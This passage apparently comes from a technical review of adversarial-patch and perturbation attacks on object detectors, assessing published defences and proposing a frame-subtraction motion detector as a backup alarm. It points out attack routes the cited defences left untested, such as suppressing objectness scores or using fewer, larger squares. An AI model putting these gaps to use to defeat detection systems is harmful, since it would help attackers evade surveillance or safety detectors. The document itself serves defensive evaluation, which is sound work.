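Yu and colleagues do not describe an attack computed through their generator. Zimmer and colleagues tested their shape count on images from their earlier attack experiments, whose patterns were designed to fool the sign classifier, not the count. An attacker who knew about the count could look for a pattern of fewer, larger squares.

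Adversarial training is easier to test with adaptive attacks, because the whole defence lies in the detector's weights. A white-box attack that uses the new weights is already adaptive, and PGD is usually run this way against a trained detector. The test is convincing only if the attack is strong, however, and one of Zhao and colleagues' results casts doubt on the strength of theirs. For YOLO-v8 trained with SALC and KGAT on M³FD, none of their five digital attacks lowered mAP below 67.1, but Gaussian noise lowered it to 60.7. The paper gives the noise's standard deviation as 6, without a unit. If that means six grey levels, the noise was about as strong as the attacks, and attacks that do less harm than comparable random noise are probably far from the worst case. If the noise was much stronger, the comparison gives no reason to doubt the attacks.

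More computation did not help the attacker in these tests, as the same detector scored 71.2 under DAG, a 150-step attack. But DAG was designed to cause wrong labels. An attacker who wants the detector to miss targets would lower the objectness of every box, and Zhao and colleagues did not test this with a small perturbation on a defended detector.

### A second detector that looks for movement

A fixed pattern has no effect on moving-object detectors that only compare frames. A system could therefore run such a detector alongside the network and raise an alarm when something moves but the network detects nothing.

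With a fixed camera, the software subtracts an earlier frame from the current one and looks for large differences. A vehicle driving across the view at 16 km/h, 300 metres from a Tau 2 camera, moves only about 0.4 pixels between frames. The software should therefore compare frames about a second apart, when the vehicle has moved roughly its own length. A parked vehicle produces no signal, and one driving straight at the camera produces little. If the camera pans, the software has to align the two frames before subtracting. A universal pattern then no longer cancels, because the alignment shifts it in one frame relative to the other, and the leftover grain could reveal the attack.

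Frame subtraction, unlike a neural network, does not add up thousands of small effects that an attacker could exploit. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most eight grey levels per frame, the difference between two frames changes by at most 16 levels. With an alarm threshold of 20 levels, such a perturbation cannot create an alarm over a still, noise-free background or hide a moving vehicle that differs from the road by more than 36 levels, even if the attacker knows the threshold. It might hide fainter vehicles, and waving trees and birds would still cause false alarms.
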